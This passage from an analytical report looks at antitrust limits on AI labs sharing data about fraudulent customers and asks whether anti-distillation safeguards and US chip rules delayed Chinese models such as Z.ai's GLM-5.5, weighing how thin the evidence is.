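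Any protection should be narrow. Sharing data that identifies a fraudulent network is easy to defend, but it would be harder to defend an agreement among the largest closed labs to refuse the same customers. Under such an agreement, a start-up that one lab had flagged by mistake could lose access to all of them, and Sacks would have better grounds for calling the labs a cartel in the making.

### Reported effects on Chinese labs

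By late November there was some evidence that the defences were slowing at least one Chinese company. Z.ai (Zhipu) missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters account in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

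Chip controls are a separate cause, and most of their effect was still to come. On 19 November a Commerce Department rule began to require licences for large amounts of computing on advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Chinese companies had used these data centres to use Nvidia's processors without importing them. Z.ai had still hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the same person said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

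Moonshot's reported difficulty is only with computing. It usually has a major release every six months and expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. That loss may not happen, and the forecast is not evidence that better defences at Anthropic or OpenAI have slowed Moonshot down.

The evidence that the defences had an effect is therefore one anonymous source's claim that they were partly responsible for one model's delay. Large training runs are often late for other reasons. If Z.ai's hope of finishing by the end of the year was realistic, the delay before the chip rule was a month or two at most. Z.ai also kept releasing models. On 23 November it published GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times that size.

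If the source is right, the delay supports both sides of the argument. Z.ai must have been getting something valuable from American models, as officials alleged, and the American companies were able to cut off some of it without a ban on open-weight models.
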